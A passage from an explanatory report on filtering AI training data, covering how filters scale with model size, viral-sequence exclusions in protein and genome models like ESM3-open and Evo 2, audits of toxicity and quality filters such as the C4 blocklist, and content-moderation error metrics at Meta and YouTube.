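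The comparison with poisoning is uncertain because attackers design poisoned documents to plant a particular behavior, while scattered ordinary papers might teach a scientific skill much less efficiently. Shilov and colleagues did not test the argument for plain filtering. They varied model size only for their own method, between 8 and 64 million parameters, and found that it confined the effects of missed text better in larger models.

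In the published runs, plain filtering also became more effective as models grew. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on proportionally more text, so the filter would have let through about 30 times as many medical tokens for the largest model as for the smallest. The largest model still fell further behind its unfiltered counterpart than the smallest did.

Roland and colleagues found the same trend from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although they trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. They suggest that small models improve on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which filtering does not prevent, while large models improve more by learning the subject itself.

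The researchers assumed in these runs that every label was accurate, which limits what the results can show about missed documents. Some labels were probably wrong, because they treated all web pages as general text. For the 800-million-parameter models, the web pages came to 13.4 billion tokens. If 0.3% of those tokens were about cybersecurity, the filtered models saw as much text on the subject as the filter removed, which was 40 million tokens of cybersecurity papers.

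The two sides may both be right, because these results compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one. Rathi and Radford's filtered models still got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered models. A filter can therefore become more effective by this measure even as the filtered model becomes more capable in the target domain, and the risk of misuse depends on the model's absolute capability.

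Unwanted abilities may also have sources other than missed documents. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that 15.3% of one image generator's outputs were unsafe, although a safety classifier had passed every image in its training pool. The researchers argue that missed images do not explain this, because the problem persisted when they used a different classifier. However, both classifiers could have missed the same unsafe images. The finding may also apply less to biology filters, since unsafe images may resemble toxic text more than the scientific knowledge those filters target.

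Larger models also make labelling harder. Rathi and Radford used labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training, and a developer training the most capable model yet would not have that option. Casper and colleagues list as open questions how much data, and of what quality, is needed to teach a dangerous capability, and how both change with scale. Rathi and Radford's label-flipping experiment is the closest to a direct test because they trained models of several sizes at each error rate, but the largest had 521 million parameters.

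## Filters on protein and genome data

Developers of models that learn from biological sequences have less trouble with labels, because public databases record which organism most sequences came from. They usually filter by that record and by similarity to sequences they want to exclude, rather than with a text classifier. Instead of a score threshold, they choose how wide a group of organisms to exclude and how distant a relative to exclude with it. In the most detailed study of this choice, wider exclusions removed more knowledge of viruses and did little measurable harm to other knowledge on average, although results varied a lot around both averages.

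### Species labels and sequence similarity

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which databases record as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the 20 standard amino acids. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings, usually by predicting hidden letters. Genome models learn from DNA, which is written with only four letters. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains that only about 2% of human DNA codes for proteins, so a genome model also has to learn what the other 98% does. Researchers use both kinds of model to predict the effects of mutations and to design new sequences.

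Protein and genome sequences give a text classifier little information, because they contain no words about their purpose. But a database entry usually names a species, and public taxonomies arrange species in a tree, so a developer can exclude a whole branch at once.

Some sequences, such as those recovered from soil or seawater, have no reliable species label. For these, developers use a similarity search, which lines up two sequences and calculates the share of positions that match. The filter removes any sequence that matches an excluded one closely enough. Excluding a wider branch of the taxonomy or accepting a weaker match has the same effect as lowering the threshold of a text filter.

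Species is only a rough guide to hazard. A filter based on species treats every protein from an excluded virus as equally dangerous and every protein from other organisms as safe.

### What Evo 2 and ESM3-open left out

Evo 2 is a genome model with up to 40 billion parameters, trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life, according to ScienceBlog's *DNA Has a Language*. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept viruses that infect bacteria. A comparison published by NVIDIA, which helped develop the model, lists the same exclusion for its predecessor, Evo. The exclusion covers plant viruses as well as human ones, but not disease-causing bacteria.

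According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, the developers reported that the exclusion made Evo 2 worse at predicting the sequences of human viruses and at related tasks. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's predictions of mutation effects had an average rank correlation of only 0.034 with 16 sets of laboratory measurements from human viruses. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model ranked the mutations in the same order as the laboratory did, and 0 would mean no relation. NVIDIA reports that Evo 2 still outperforms specialised models at a range of other predictions. Measuring how much ability the filter removed, and how much it harmed the model's other predictions, would require a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

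The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model with 1.4 billion parameters from the company EvolutionaryScale, did make that comparison. Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, reasoned that a protein model's performance depends on how many similar sequences it has seen, so they removed similar sequences as well as the listed ones. They drew up two lists:

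- about 4 million viral sequences that closely match almost nothing except other viral sequences
- 187,000 further sequences, most of them non-viral, from organisms on the US government's list of dangerous agents and toxins

The filter removed every sequence in the training data that matched either list with more than a set level of similarity, 10.6 million in total. That is about 0.4% of the 2.78 billion natural proteins in the model's training data, according to EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*.

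| Test | Without the filter | ESM3-open |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation effects, 28 viral sets (rank correlation) | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Mutation effects, 189 non-viral sets (rank correlation) | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Structure of viral proteins (score from 0 to 1) | 0.60 | 0.56 |

A table of how often one amino acid replaces another also scores about 0.17 on the viral sets, though it contains no information about particular viruses. Hayes and colleagues conclude that ESM3-open has essentially no information about how the viral families in the test evolve, so the filter looks nearly complete on this test. However, the model's score for predicting viral structures fell by only 0.04, which makes the filter look weak there.

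ESM3 also accepts keywords that describe what a protein does, and its developers filtered these with something like a blocklist. They removed 9,462 of 68,103 keywords (14%) that were linked to viruses or toxins. To limit false positives, they kept general terms such as "extracellular region" that also describe harmless proteins.

### Four exclusions and five model sizes

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues directly compared exclusions of different widths. They trained 23 models, with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, on either a full database of about 50 million proteins or one of four filtered versions. Each wider exclusion, or tier, contains all the narrower ones. The last two columns show how much worse the filtered models with 650 million parameters did on viral proteins.

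| Tier | What the filter removes | Sequences removed | Share of data | Rise in viral loss | Fall in viral contact precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% | 0.102 | 0.41 points |
| 2 | Virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% | Not given | Not given |
| 1 | All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% | 0.125 | 1.70 points |
| 0 | All viruses and similar proteins | 2,363,337 | 4.77% | 0.161 | 3.60 points |

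The researchers used two even narrower tiers only for testing. One contains viruses on official lists of dangerous pathogens, and the other contains a single type of virus.

Tiers 2 and 3 group viruses by family, so a single virus with a recorded human host puts its whole family into tier 3, including relatives that infect only animals. The researchers also found that nine entries on the official lists had no automatic match in the taxonomy, and that three viruses known to cause human disease had no human host on record. They added all twelve by hand and removed one false match, but a filter that relied on the databases alone would have made these mistakes without anyone noticing.

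They tested the models on three tasks. In language modelling, they hid one amino acid at a time and measured each model's loss in predicting it. For mutation effects, they compared each model's ranking of mutations with laboratory results, using 31 viral and 186 non-viral sets. The third task was to predict which amino acids at least 24 positions apart in the chain touch each other in the folded protein, using 1,403 viral structures and the same number of non-viral ones of similar length.

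The next table shows how the tier 1 filter changed performance on viral proteins at each model size.

| Parameters | Rise in viral loss | Change in rank correlation, mutation effects | Change in contact precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | No material drop |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | No material drop |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | −1.58 points |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | −1.70 points |
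| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | −2.80 points |

A 0.173 rise in loss means that the filtered model gave the correct amino acid about 16% less probability. On non-viral proteins, the loss changed by no more than 0.008 at any model size. ESM3-open's 0.11 drop in viral mutation score fits this pattern well, since its size is between those of the two largest models here, although its design and filter were different.

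The filtered models still improved with size, but more slowly, as with Rathi and Radford's medical filter. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 without a filter and by 0.071 with one.

How wide the exclusion should be depends on the task. Tier 0 removes 42 times as many sequences as tier 3, the narrowest filter, but at 650 million parameters it raised the viral loss only 1.6 times as much. The drop in contact precision, however, was almost nine times as large under tier 0.

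The researchers trained only one model for each setting, so small differences may be due to chance. That could explain why the two largest filtered models did slightly better than the unfiltered ones at predicting contacts in non-viral proteins. The models used the same design as the original ESM-2 models but were trained for less than a third as long. The filter's effect on viral loss was still growing when training ended, so it may be larger in a full run than these figures show.

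### One family accounts for most of the loss

The drop of 0.124 at 3 billion parameters is an average over 31 sets of measurements, and few of them are close to it. Six of the sets came from a single viral family, for which the correlation fell by 0.342, and those six account for more than half of the drop. For two other families, with 14 sets between them, the correlation fell by only 0.018 and 0.010. The increase in language modelling loss was even more concentrated, with the same viral family accounting for about 77.5% of it among families with at least 20 test sequences.

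Without this family in the benchmark, the average drop would have been about 0.07. The reported average therefore depends partly on which viruses laboratories have chosen to study, and a developer worried about another family could learn very little from it.

More important for safety, at 650 million parameters the tier 1 filter raised the loss by only 0.070 on proteins from viruses on the official lists of dangerous pathogens, compared with 0.361 on proteins from human-infecting viruses that are not on the lists. The average over all viral proteins, 0.125, therefore overstates the filter's effect on the listed viruses by almost a factor of two.

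A small drop does not necessarily mean that the filter failed. The unfiltered model may have predicted a family so poorly that there was almost nothing to lose. The data support this explanation, at least in part. In the two largest models with the tier 0 filter, the families that the unfiltered model predicted best tended to lose the most, with a correlation of about 0.5. Alternatively, the filtered model may have learned about the family from similar proteins that stayed in the data. To tell these explanations apart, a developer needs each family's scores with and without the filter, not just the difference between them.

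### Why similar non-viral proteins may be leakage

Of the 2.36 million proteins that tier 0 removes, about 1.93 million have a non-viral label. They are in the tier because they match a viral protein at 30% or more of their positions, over at least 80% of their length. If all proteins labeled viral were hazardous and all others were not, these 1.93 million would be false positives, and the filter's precision would be 18%.

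But the aim is to keep a model from learning about viral proteins, and it can learn much of the same thing from their close relatives. Viruses and their hosts exchange genes, and animals inherit fragments of viruses that infected their ancestors. *Deep mining reveals the diversity of endogenous viral elements in vertebrate genomes* reports finding 2,040 such fragments in the published genomes of 295 vertebrates, along with 17 sequences from actual viruses. A filter that goes by species would label all of these as animal DNA and keep them. Evo 2's training data includes animal genomes, so it probably contains some such fragments, though many may be too short or too altered for a model to learn much from them.

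In Maiwald and colleagues' two smallest models, removing proteins similar to viral ones, as well as the viral proteins themselves, had no detectable further effect on viral loss. In the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, removing viral proteins alone raised viral loss by 0.173, and removing the similar proteins too raised it by another 0.086. That model had evidently been learning about viruses from proteins that aren't labeled viral in any database. This is some of the most direct evidence that larger models learn more from the material a filter misses.

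Removing the relatives barely changed the average loss on non-viral proteins, which stayed within 0.006 of the unfiltered models', but this average could hide damage to the harmless proteins closest to the target, as an MMLU score can for text. The relatives are only about 4% of all non-viral proteins, so a random test sample of 3,000 would contain about 120 of them. If their loss rose by 0.15, nearly as much as the viral loss did in the same comparison at 650 million parameters, the average would rise by only 0.006.

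ESM3-open's developers made the opposite choice and left viral proteins that resemble cellular ones off their viral list. This protects the cellular proteins from removal but may leave the viral proteins in the training data.

### Knowledge that remains despite the exclusion

Wei and colleagues tested a version of Evo 2 with 7 billion parameters and concluded that current exclusions may not be very effective, partly because the model may contain information relevant to the excluded viruses even though it never trained on them. In their summary of the work, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson add that Evo 2's predictive ability is modest. The correlation for mutation effects was only around 0.2, which they call "far too low for reliable malicious use".

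Even if a filter misses no viral sequences, a model can learn some of what applies to viral proteins from harmless ones, because viral proteins are made of the same amino acids as other proteins and fold according to the same chemistry. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that ESM3-open's internal representations separate viral proteins from cellular ones, although the model was trained without viral sequences.

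Further training on the removed sequences can also restore the lost performance, so Maiwald and colleagues suggest that developers may need to control access to the models or the data as well.

### Vaccine research, surveillance and controlled access

As with WMDP-Bio, a lower score on the viral tests counts as success for the filter, even when the model becomes less useful to virologists. Predicting which mutations a viral protein can tolerate could help an attacker, but it could also help researchers anticipate new variants or choose a vaccine target.

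*Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, which introduced the viral language model LucaVirus, explains why virologists want such models. Viruses evolve so fast that standard searches for similar sequences often fail to recognise new ones, which slows research into what those viruses do. The paper adds that technical and biosafety problems have limited the use of the ESM and Evo models in virology. LucaVirus also shows that one developer's voluntary decision to exclude viral data does not stop another from training on it.

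It is hard to say how much research the exclusions have held back. Even the unfiltered version of ESM3-open was mediocre at assessing viral mutations. Some public health uses may still be possible with the filter. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* suggests that a model's internal representations could help screen sequences for viral content, and this seems to hold for ESM3-open. The objection that the exclusions hold back research is stronger for tasks that need detailed knowledge of a particular virus, which the exclusions are designed to remove.

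Supporters of controlled access argue that developers can restrict who uses viral data instead of deleting it or giving it to everyone. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes sorting tools by risk and checking who wants to use the riskier ones, with criteria for deciding whether a user is legitimate and practices for verifying identity. A developer could then train one model on viral data for approved researchers and release another, trained on filtered data, to the public.

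*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, Science, 2026) proposes restricting the data itself through Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered from 0 to 4, with tighter access at each level. A Lawfare interview about the proposal discusses the difficulty of classifying data by the capabilities it could give a model, rather than by the pathogen it comes from. Classifying by capability is more precise in principle, since data from one virus need not all be treated alike. But someone has to judge what a model could learn from each dataset, which is much harder than looking up a species. The restrictions would cover about 1% of biological data, according to *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with a co-author of the paper.

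False positives do less harm when data is restricted rather than deleted. Researchers can still apply for access to a harmless dataset in a restricted tier, so the mistake causes a delay rather than a permanent gap in what models can learn. This justifies restricting more data than a developer would be willing to delete. However, the checks on users will also produce errors, and researchers without a well-known employer may find it harder to get approval.

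*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the concern that Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal could cause harmful delays in an outbreak. When a new virus appears, researchers around the world need its data at once, before anyone can know how dangerous the virus is or which level the data belongs in. A system of this kind would probably need a fast exception for emergencies, though a mistaken release could also do the most harm during an emergency.

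Maiwald and colleagues' results offer some support for controlling data. When they removed only some viral families from the training data, models with 650 million parameters performed worse mostly on those families. Restricting data on a few families might therefore keep public models from learning about them without affecting the rest of virology. But most of the relevant protein data is already public, so new controls would mainly affect data that laboratories have yet to publish.

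## Inspections of what filters removed

Because test scores do not show which subjects a filter's mistakes affect, some researchers have examined the documents it removed. O'Brien and colleagues published a small inspection of their biology filter, but most of the evidence comes from older filters for toxic or low-quality web text. In nearly all of these studies, the filters removed far more text from some topics, dialects or formats than from others, and much of the removed text was harmless.

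### Medical papers, basketball and oil prices

O'Brien and colleagues read several randomly chosen documents from each source in their annealing data and printed two documents per source that the filter with the 0.0105 threshold had removed.

| Source | Removed documents |
|---|---|
| Scientific papers | A review of infection as a possible cause of Crohn's disease; a study of RNA in the blood of hepatitis B patients |
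| Web pages | A report on lung transplant rejection in mice; a news story about oil prices |
| Wikipedia | A 2020 college basketball tournament; combination antibiotics |
| StackExchange, a question-and-answer site | A question about sequencing RNA from single cells; a question about protecting a program's code |
| FLAN, a collection of language tasks | Sentences to translate into French; an article about deadly viruses to summarise |
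| Camel, a set of science questions and answers | Proteins and the progress of prostate cancer; changing amoxicillin to work on resistant bacteria |

Scientific papers made up the vast majority of the removed documents, as one would expect from a classifier trained mainly on papers. The ones the researchers read were mostly about biomedicine, public health and virology. However, a review of Crohn's disease seems unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. The researchers do not label each example as right or wrong, but they consider Wikipedia pages on drugs and antimicrobial resistance to be probably correct removals. Someone with a narrower idea of what is hazardous would count many more false positives.

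Four of the examples are errors by any standard. The basketball page is about a tournament that organisers cancelled after its first day because of COVID-19, and the oil story is about a new strain of the virus reducing demand. O'Brien and colleagues found that non-technical pages about the pandemic were a common source of false positives. These pages share vocabulary with virology papers, and at such a low threshold even a slightly raised classifier score is enough to remove a page.

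The researchers suspect that the classifier misjudged the French exercise because it was trained only on English. That does not explain why the blocklist had already flagged the exercise. One of its sentences is about vector graphics, and "vector" also has a meaning in biology, so ambiguous words may have contributed.

They don't explain why the filter removed the programming question, which asks how to stop people from reverse-engineering compiled code. Ambiguity may again be the reason, since programmers and geneticists both use the word "assemblies". The classifier had probably also seen few programming questions in training.

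The second-stage classifier seems to have corrected some kinds of error much better than others. O'Brien and colleagues think most of the removed StackExchange documents were false positives, and the classifier restored a large share of what the blocklist alone would have removed from that site. For scientific papers and web pages, the filters with and without the classifier removed mostly the same documents. If many of those papers were harmless, the classifier did little for the documents that most needed careful review.

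These examples fit the researchers' view that their false positive rates are probably high, but two documents per source are too few to estimate a rate. The table also gives every source equal space, although papers dominated the removals. Errors like the basketball page are therefore probably rarer than the table suggests, and removals of ordinary medical research are probably more common.

### The C4 blocklist

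The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) is a widely used collection of English web pages from 2019. Its creators deleted every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words, originally used to keep offensive terms out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without this filter.

The blocklist removed 7.6% of the pages, reducing the corpus from 395 million to 365 million. It removed 21% of the text, because the deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. Long pages are more likely to be removed when a single word is enough to exclude a page, or when a filter scores documents in chunks. In a Hindi corpus described in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), the 498,892 documents set aside for high toxicity scores were also longer, averaging nearly three times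 the length of the documents kept. The developers saved them as a separate subset for later study, which most developers do not do.

Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 pages that the C4 blocklist had removed and used software to sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sixteen groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. The others included groups on science, medicine and health, and on law and politics. This suggests that the list removed a good deal of text its makers had no reason to exclude, though some of the remaining 69% may still have been harmful, since a page about politics can also be abusive.

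The researchers also looked at which groups of people the removed pages mentioned. Words for sexual orientations were the most likely to appear on removed pages, ahead of words for racial and ethnic groups. In a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were not offensive or sexual. Several of these pages discussed same-sex marriage or relationships. Most of the sampled pages were therefore ones the list was meant to remove, but the wrongly removed pages were concentrated on one subject.

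The differences between dialects were larger still. A language model sorted the pages by the variety of English they most resembled. The blocklist had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English and 7.2% in other varieties. Nobody checked how many of the pages in each dialect were offensive, so these removal rates don't show how many removals were false positives. The model had learned its categories from tweets and may have put some informal or vulgar pages in the wrong group, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain by sorting errors alone.

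Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web text. One of their reasons is that blocklists also produce false negatives, since people can write hateful or lewd things without using any listed word.

### Why toxicity classifiers flag harmless speech

A classifier can take context into account, but it can also learn prejudices from its labelled examples. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways this happens. Annotators who do not know African American English often mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse targets minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often in correctly labelled toxic comments. A classifier trained on either kind of example may treat the dialect or the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

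Xu and colleagues tested four ways of making an existing model, GPT-2, less toxic, all of which relied on labelled comments. None was a pretraining filter, although one continued the model's training on non-toxic text only. With one of the other methods, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. Making the treatment stronger widened the gap between dialects.

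Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found a similar problem with actual pretraining filters. They scored C4 with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier trained on online comments, and trained models on what was left after filtering at three thresholds. A threshold of 0.2 kept 85% of the documents, 0.1 kept 57% and 0.05 kept 22%.

The researchers describe the classifier's scores as calibrated, so the scores can be used to roughly estimate false positives. At the strictest setting, the filter removed 78% of the corpus. Documents that scored between 0.05 and 0.1 made up 35% of the corpus, and at least 90% of these should have been harmless. Another 28% scored between 0.1 and 0.2, and at least 80% of those should have been harmless. Only 0.6% of the corpus scored 0.5 or more. If the scores are as accurate for web pages as for the comments the classifier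 was trained on, more than three quarters of the removed documents were harmless. The scores may well be less accurate for web pages, but only a large error would change the conclusion.

Human raters judged text written by the models and found far fewer toxic passages among the high-scoring ones than expected from the scores, especially for the most heavily filtered models. The wrongly scored passages often contained identity terms. For the model with the strictest filter, 30.2% of the passages that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

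### Topic, occupation and format in quality filters

Developers also filter web text for quality, often with a classifier that gives higher scores to pages resembling Wikipedia or other edited writing. These filters have no safety purpose, but they show how a criterion that sounds general can filter text by subject. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) applied ten quality and language filters to pages from 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves on an "about" page.

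One quality classifier gave higher scores to text like Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. When set to remove the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, it removed 33% of those by home inspectors and 24% of those by estate agents. A set of simple rules about length, repetition and symbols removed 19% of the pages from legal websites and 47% of those from websites about women's fashion. The quality classifiers' scores generally depended more on a page's topic than on where its owner lived or whether the owner was a person or an organisation.

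Language filters made mistakes similar to the one with the French translation exercise. One filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from a website in Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, even though Lucy and colleagues had studied only pages that another language filter had classed as probably English. Some pages contained passages in two languages, and in others the filters mistook product, personal or place names for foreign text. Pages from Asia still scored lower after the researchers accounted for topic.

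Technical writing also does badly under quality filters. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, found that a widely used quality classifier gave low scores to biomedical papers, other academic text and computer code. They warn that such filters may remove useful specialised text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that FineWeb, a more recent process for cleaning web data, kept only 0.3% of a set of real technical documentation, while C4's rules kept about half. FineWeb applies many rules in sequence, including several on repetition and formatting, and reference pages full of short lines and code probably break at least one of them.

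A biology filter in the same pipeline adds to these losses. A medical paper has to pass the quality, language and safety filters, and all three may wrongly remove the same kind of document.

### More recent audits of toxicity filters

The newest studies compare several filters on the same text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on web pages from 2024 and counted the mentions of named people each one removed. A list of sexual vocabulary removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. A profanity classifier removed 0.89% and 0.21%, respectively. Perspective API, at a threshold of 0.8, removed very little, at almost equal rates for the two groups.

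Some of the difference comes from correct removals. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among Western women mentioned in the sentences that the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed, but it was not among the most common in the unfiltered text. Unequal removal rates are not enough to show that a filter makes errors, because even a perfect filter will remove more text about some groups than others if hazardous text mentions them more often. A perfect biology filter, for example, would remove a disproportionate amount of text about virologists.

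The profanity classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that another toxicity classifier had flagged. Inspecting the text one filter discarded may therefore reveal little about what another discarded, even if both have the same purpose.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two linguistics students to read 500 sentences from web pages and decide whether to remove each one, considering both the harm of keeping it and the harm of losing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of what four pretraining filters flagged. One toxicity classifier had flagged a sentence about how clinicians examine warts. One of the students wanted to keep it because people with the condition might need the information.

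The 88.5% is a poor estimate of how often these filters are wrong. The researchers chose many of the sentences because automated systems disagreed on them, so they are probably harder to judge than average. The two students also disagreed with each other fairly often. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.46, well below the 0.81 in the study of dual-use biology concepts. They judged single sentences, while many corpus filters delete whole documents.

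This audit also found that the group most affected depends on the filter. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the sexual vocabulary list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged a slightly larger share of the sentences mentioning cisgender people. The sexual vocabulary list flagged 99.3% of the sentences in this set that mentioned Central Americans, while the two classifiers flagged 8.1% and 0.4%. A figure as high as 99.3% may come from a few repetitive websites, although that explanation is not in the paper.

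### How a 1% removal rate can hide a 40% loss

Because errors cluster, the overall share of text a filter removes is a poor guide to its effect on any one field. Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents, of which 500,000 are about virology.

| | Virology | Everything else | Whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 500,000 | 99.5 million | 100 million |
| Removed | 200,000 | 800,000 | 1 million |
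| Share removed | 40% | 0.8% | 1% |

Suppose also that 10,000 documents are hazardous, all of them about virology, and that the filter catches 9,500. It has then removed 190,500 of the 490,000 harmless virology documents, a false positive rate of 39% in that field. The rate for the whole corpus is just under 1%. A developer could truthfully report that figure and a recall of 95%, and readers could not tell from them how much harmless virology the filter had removed.

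Reading the removed documents would not reveal the loss either. About one in five would be about virology, but that would also be true if the filter had removed only 20,000 virology documents and 80,000 others. The corpus would then have lost 4% of its virology documents instead of 40%. To tell these cases apart, an inspector needs to know how many virology documents the filter kept. O'Brien and colleagues report that most of the removed documents were papers, but they do not report what share of each medical field's papers the filter removed.

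The same effect occurred in C4. The published percentages imply that the blocklist removed about 185,000 pages in African American English. These were 42% of all such pages, but only about 0.6% of the 30 million pages removed. A random sample of 1,000 removed pages would contain about six of them on average, and a reader would probably not notice anything unusual. Dodge and colleagues found the loss because they could compare the corpus before and after the blocklist.

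The losses behind the virology figure could also be uneven. For example, the filter might have kept nearly all text on plant viruses and removed most hospital text about measles tests.

### Whether the model needed the lost text

Filters can remove many documents from a field without much effect on the model, and the only way to find out is to train one. Longpre and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 with different filters, then trained them further on each task before testing them. Their quality classifier gave biomedical and academic text low scores, but models trained with the mildest quality filter did about 6% better on biomedical and academic questions than models trained without it. The filter may have removed more bad pages than useful ones, or the useful pages it removed may have repeated information found in others.

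Toxicity filtering made models less likely to write toxic text, but also worse at recognising it and at answering questions on most unrelated subjects. The smaller amount of data, which Longpre and colleagues note as a possible explanation for the poorer answers, seems unlikely to be the only cause. A quality filter that removed 27% of the documents improved question-answering scores by 1.2% on average, while a toxicity filter that removed 24% lowered them by 2.0%. However, the quality filters also made models more likely to produce toxic text.

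Welbl and colleagues found that uneven removal affects the trained model. Their model trained on unfiltered data predicted text about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Models trained on filtered data predicted both less well, and the decline was larger for text about female actors. Among the ethnic groups tested, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. These results measure how well the models predict text, and the researchers warn that even a small difference in loss can hide poor output on particular topics.

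### What the filters kept

Leakage can't be measured from discarded text, but Stranisci and colleagues also checked 257,210 sentences that all four of their filters had passed. They used three guardrail models, which AI companies and researchers use to detect harmful requests and replies. Each guardrail flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 sentences, many of them for privacy, copyright or politics, which the filters were not designed to catch. One guardrail flagged 2,948 sentences for toxicity or harmful portrayals of people, which three of the filters target.

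These are probably not all false negatives, because the two students would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged in the 500-sentence sample. The guardrails therefore appear at least as prone to false alarms as the filters. An automated check of the retained text can find candidate false negatives, but a person still has to read them.

A developer also can't rely on a quality filter to remove what a safety filter missed. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that a quality filter modelled on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences but at least 90% of those that toxicity filters had flagged. Another, modelled on pages popular with Reddit users, kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. Both filters kept flagged sentences at a higher rate, perhaps because harmful sentences often appear in long, well-written documents. Longpre and colleagues found that books scored high on both quality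 and toxicity. A well-written paper with hazardous details could also pass a quality filter.

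## Content moderation and image matching on large platforms

Social media companies have to measure both kinds of error at a very large scale. The biggest ones regularly estimate how much prohibited material they missed and how often they removed harmless material. The companies produce these figures themselves, and the definitions behind them change, but the filter studies described so far include no comparable estimates for a whole corpus.

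### Sampling what stayed up

A platform can't directly count the prohibited posts it missed, because it doesn't know which ones they are. Facebook publishes a "proactive rate", the share of removed content that it found before anyone reported it. The rate for hate speech was over 97% in 2021, but Facebook (2021) acknowledged that the rate does not measure what the company is missing. If its software found 97 hateful posts, users reported three, and another 10,000 stayed up unreported, the rate would still be 97%.

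Facebook's owner, Meta, and YouTube both estimate missed violations by sampling what people saw. Meta calls its measure prevalence. Facebook (2019) argued for it because it also covers content that nobody detected or reported. YouTube's measure is the violative view rate. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*, reviewers check a sample of viewed videos, and the company uses the results to estimate the share of all views that went to videos that break its rules. The published range is a 95% confidence interval, which does not account for reviewers' mistakes. The measure excludes spam and live broadcasts.

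The violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos that break the platform's rules, fell from 0.63–0.72% in the last quarter of 2017 to 0.08–0.09% in the last quarter of 2024, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. It rose to 0.14–0.15% in the second quarter of 2025, according to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025). At that rate, about 1.5 million of every billion views are of videos that break the rules.

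Some of the 2025 rise came from YouTube tightening its policy on online gambling early that year. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* gives this as the cause of a slight increase in the rate. Videos that had been allowed became violations, so the measured rate of misses went up even if detection was as good as before. A pretraining filter's leakage would rise in the same way if its developer adopted a broader definition of hazardous biology.

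Both measures give the prohibited share of what people saw, which is different from recall. That share can fall because the filter improved, fewer people posted prohibited material, or the prohibited material that stayed up attracted fewer viewers.

Labelling takes a lot of reviewers' time, and platforms have started to automate it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that uses machine learning to help choose the sample and a large language model to label it. Meta is also beginning to use AI to measure prevalence. Automation makes frequent measurement practical, but the models that check the results may make the same mistakes as the ones that enforce the rules.

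### Meta's attempt to make fewer mistakes

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek, quoted in Platformer's *Facebook admits its mistakes* (2022), argues that moderation always involves error, so one question is "which kinds of errors should be preferred". Meta changed which errors it preferred in January 2025. At the end of 2024 it was removing millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two in ten removals may have been mistakes, excluding its action against large spam attacks.

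According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. For less serious violations, it relied more on users' reports. Meta says these steps halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that the reduction had reached more than 75%.

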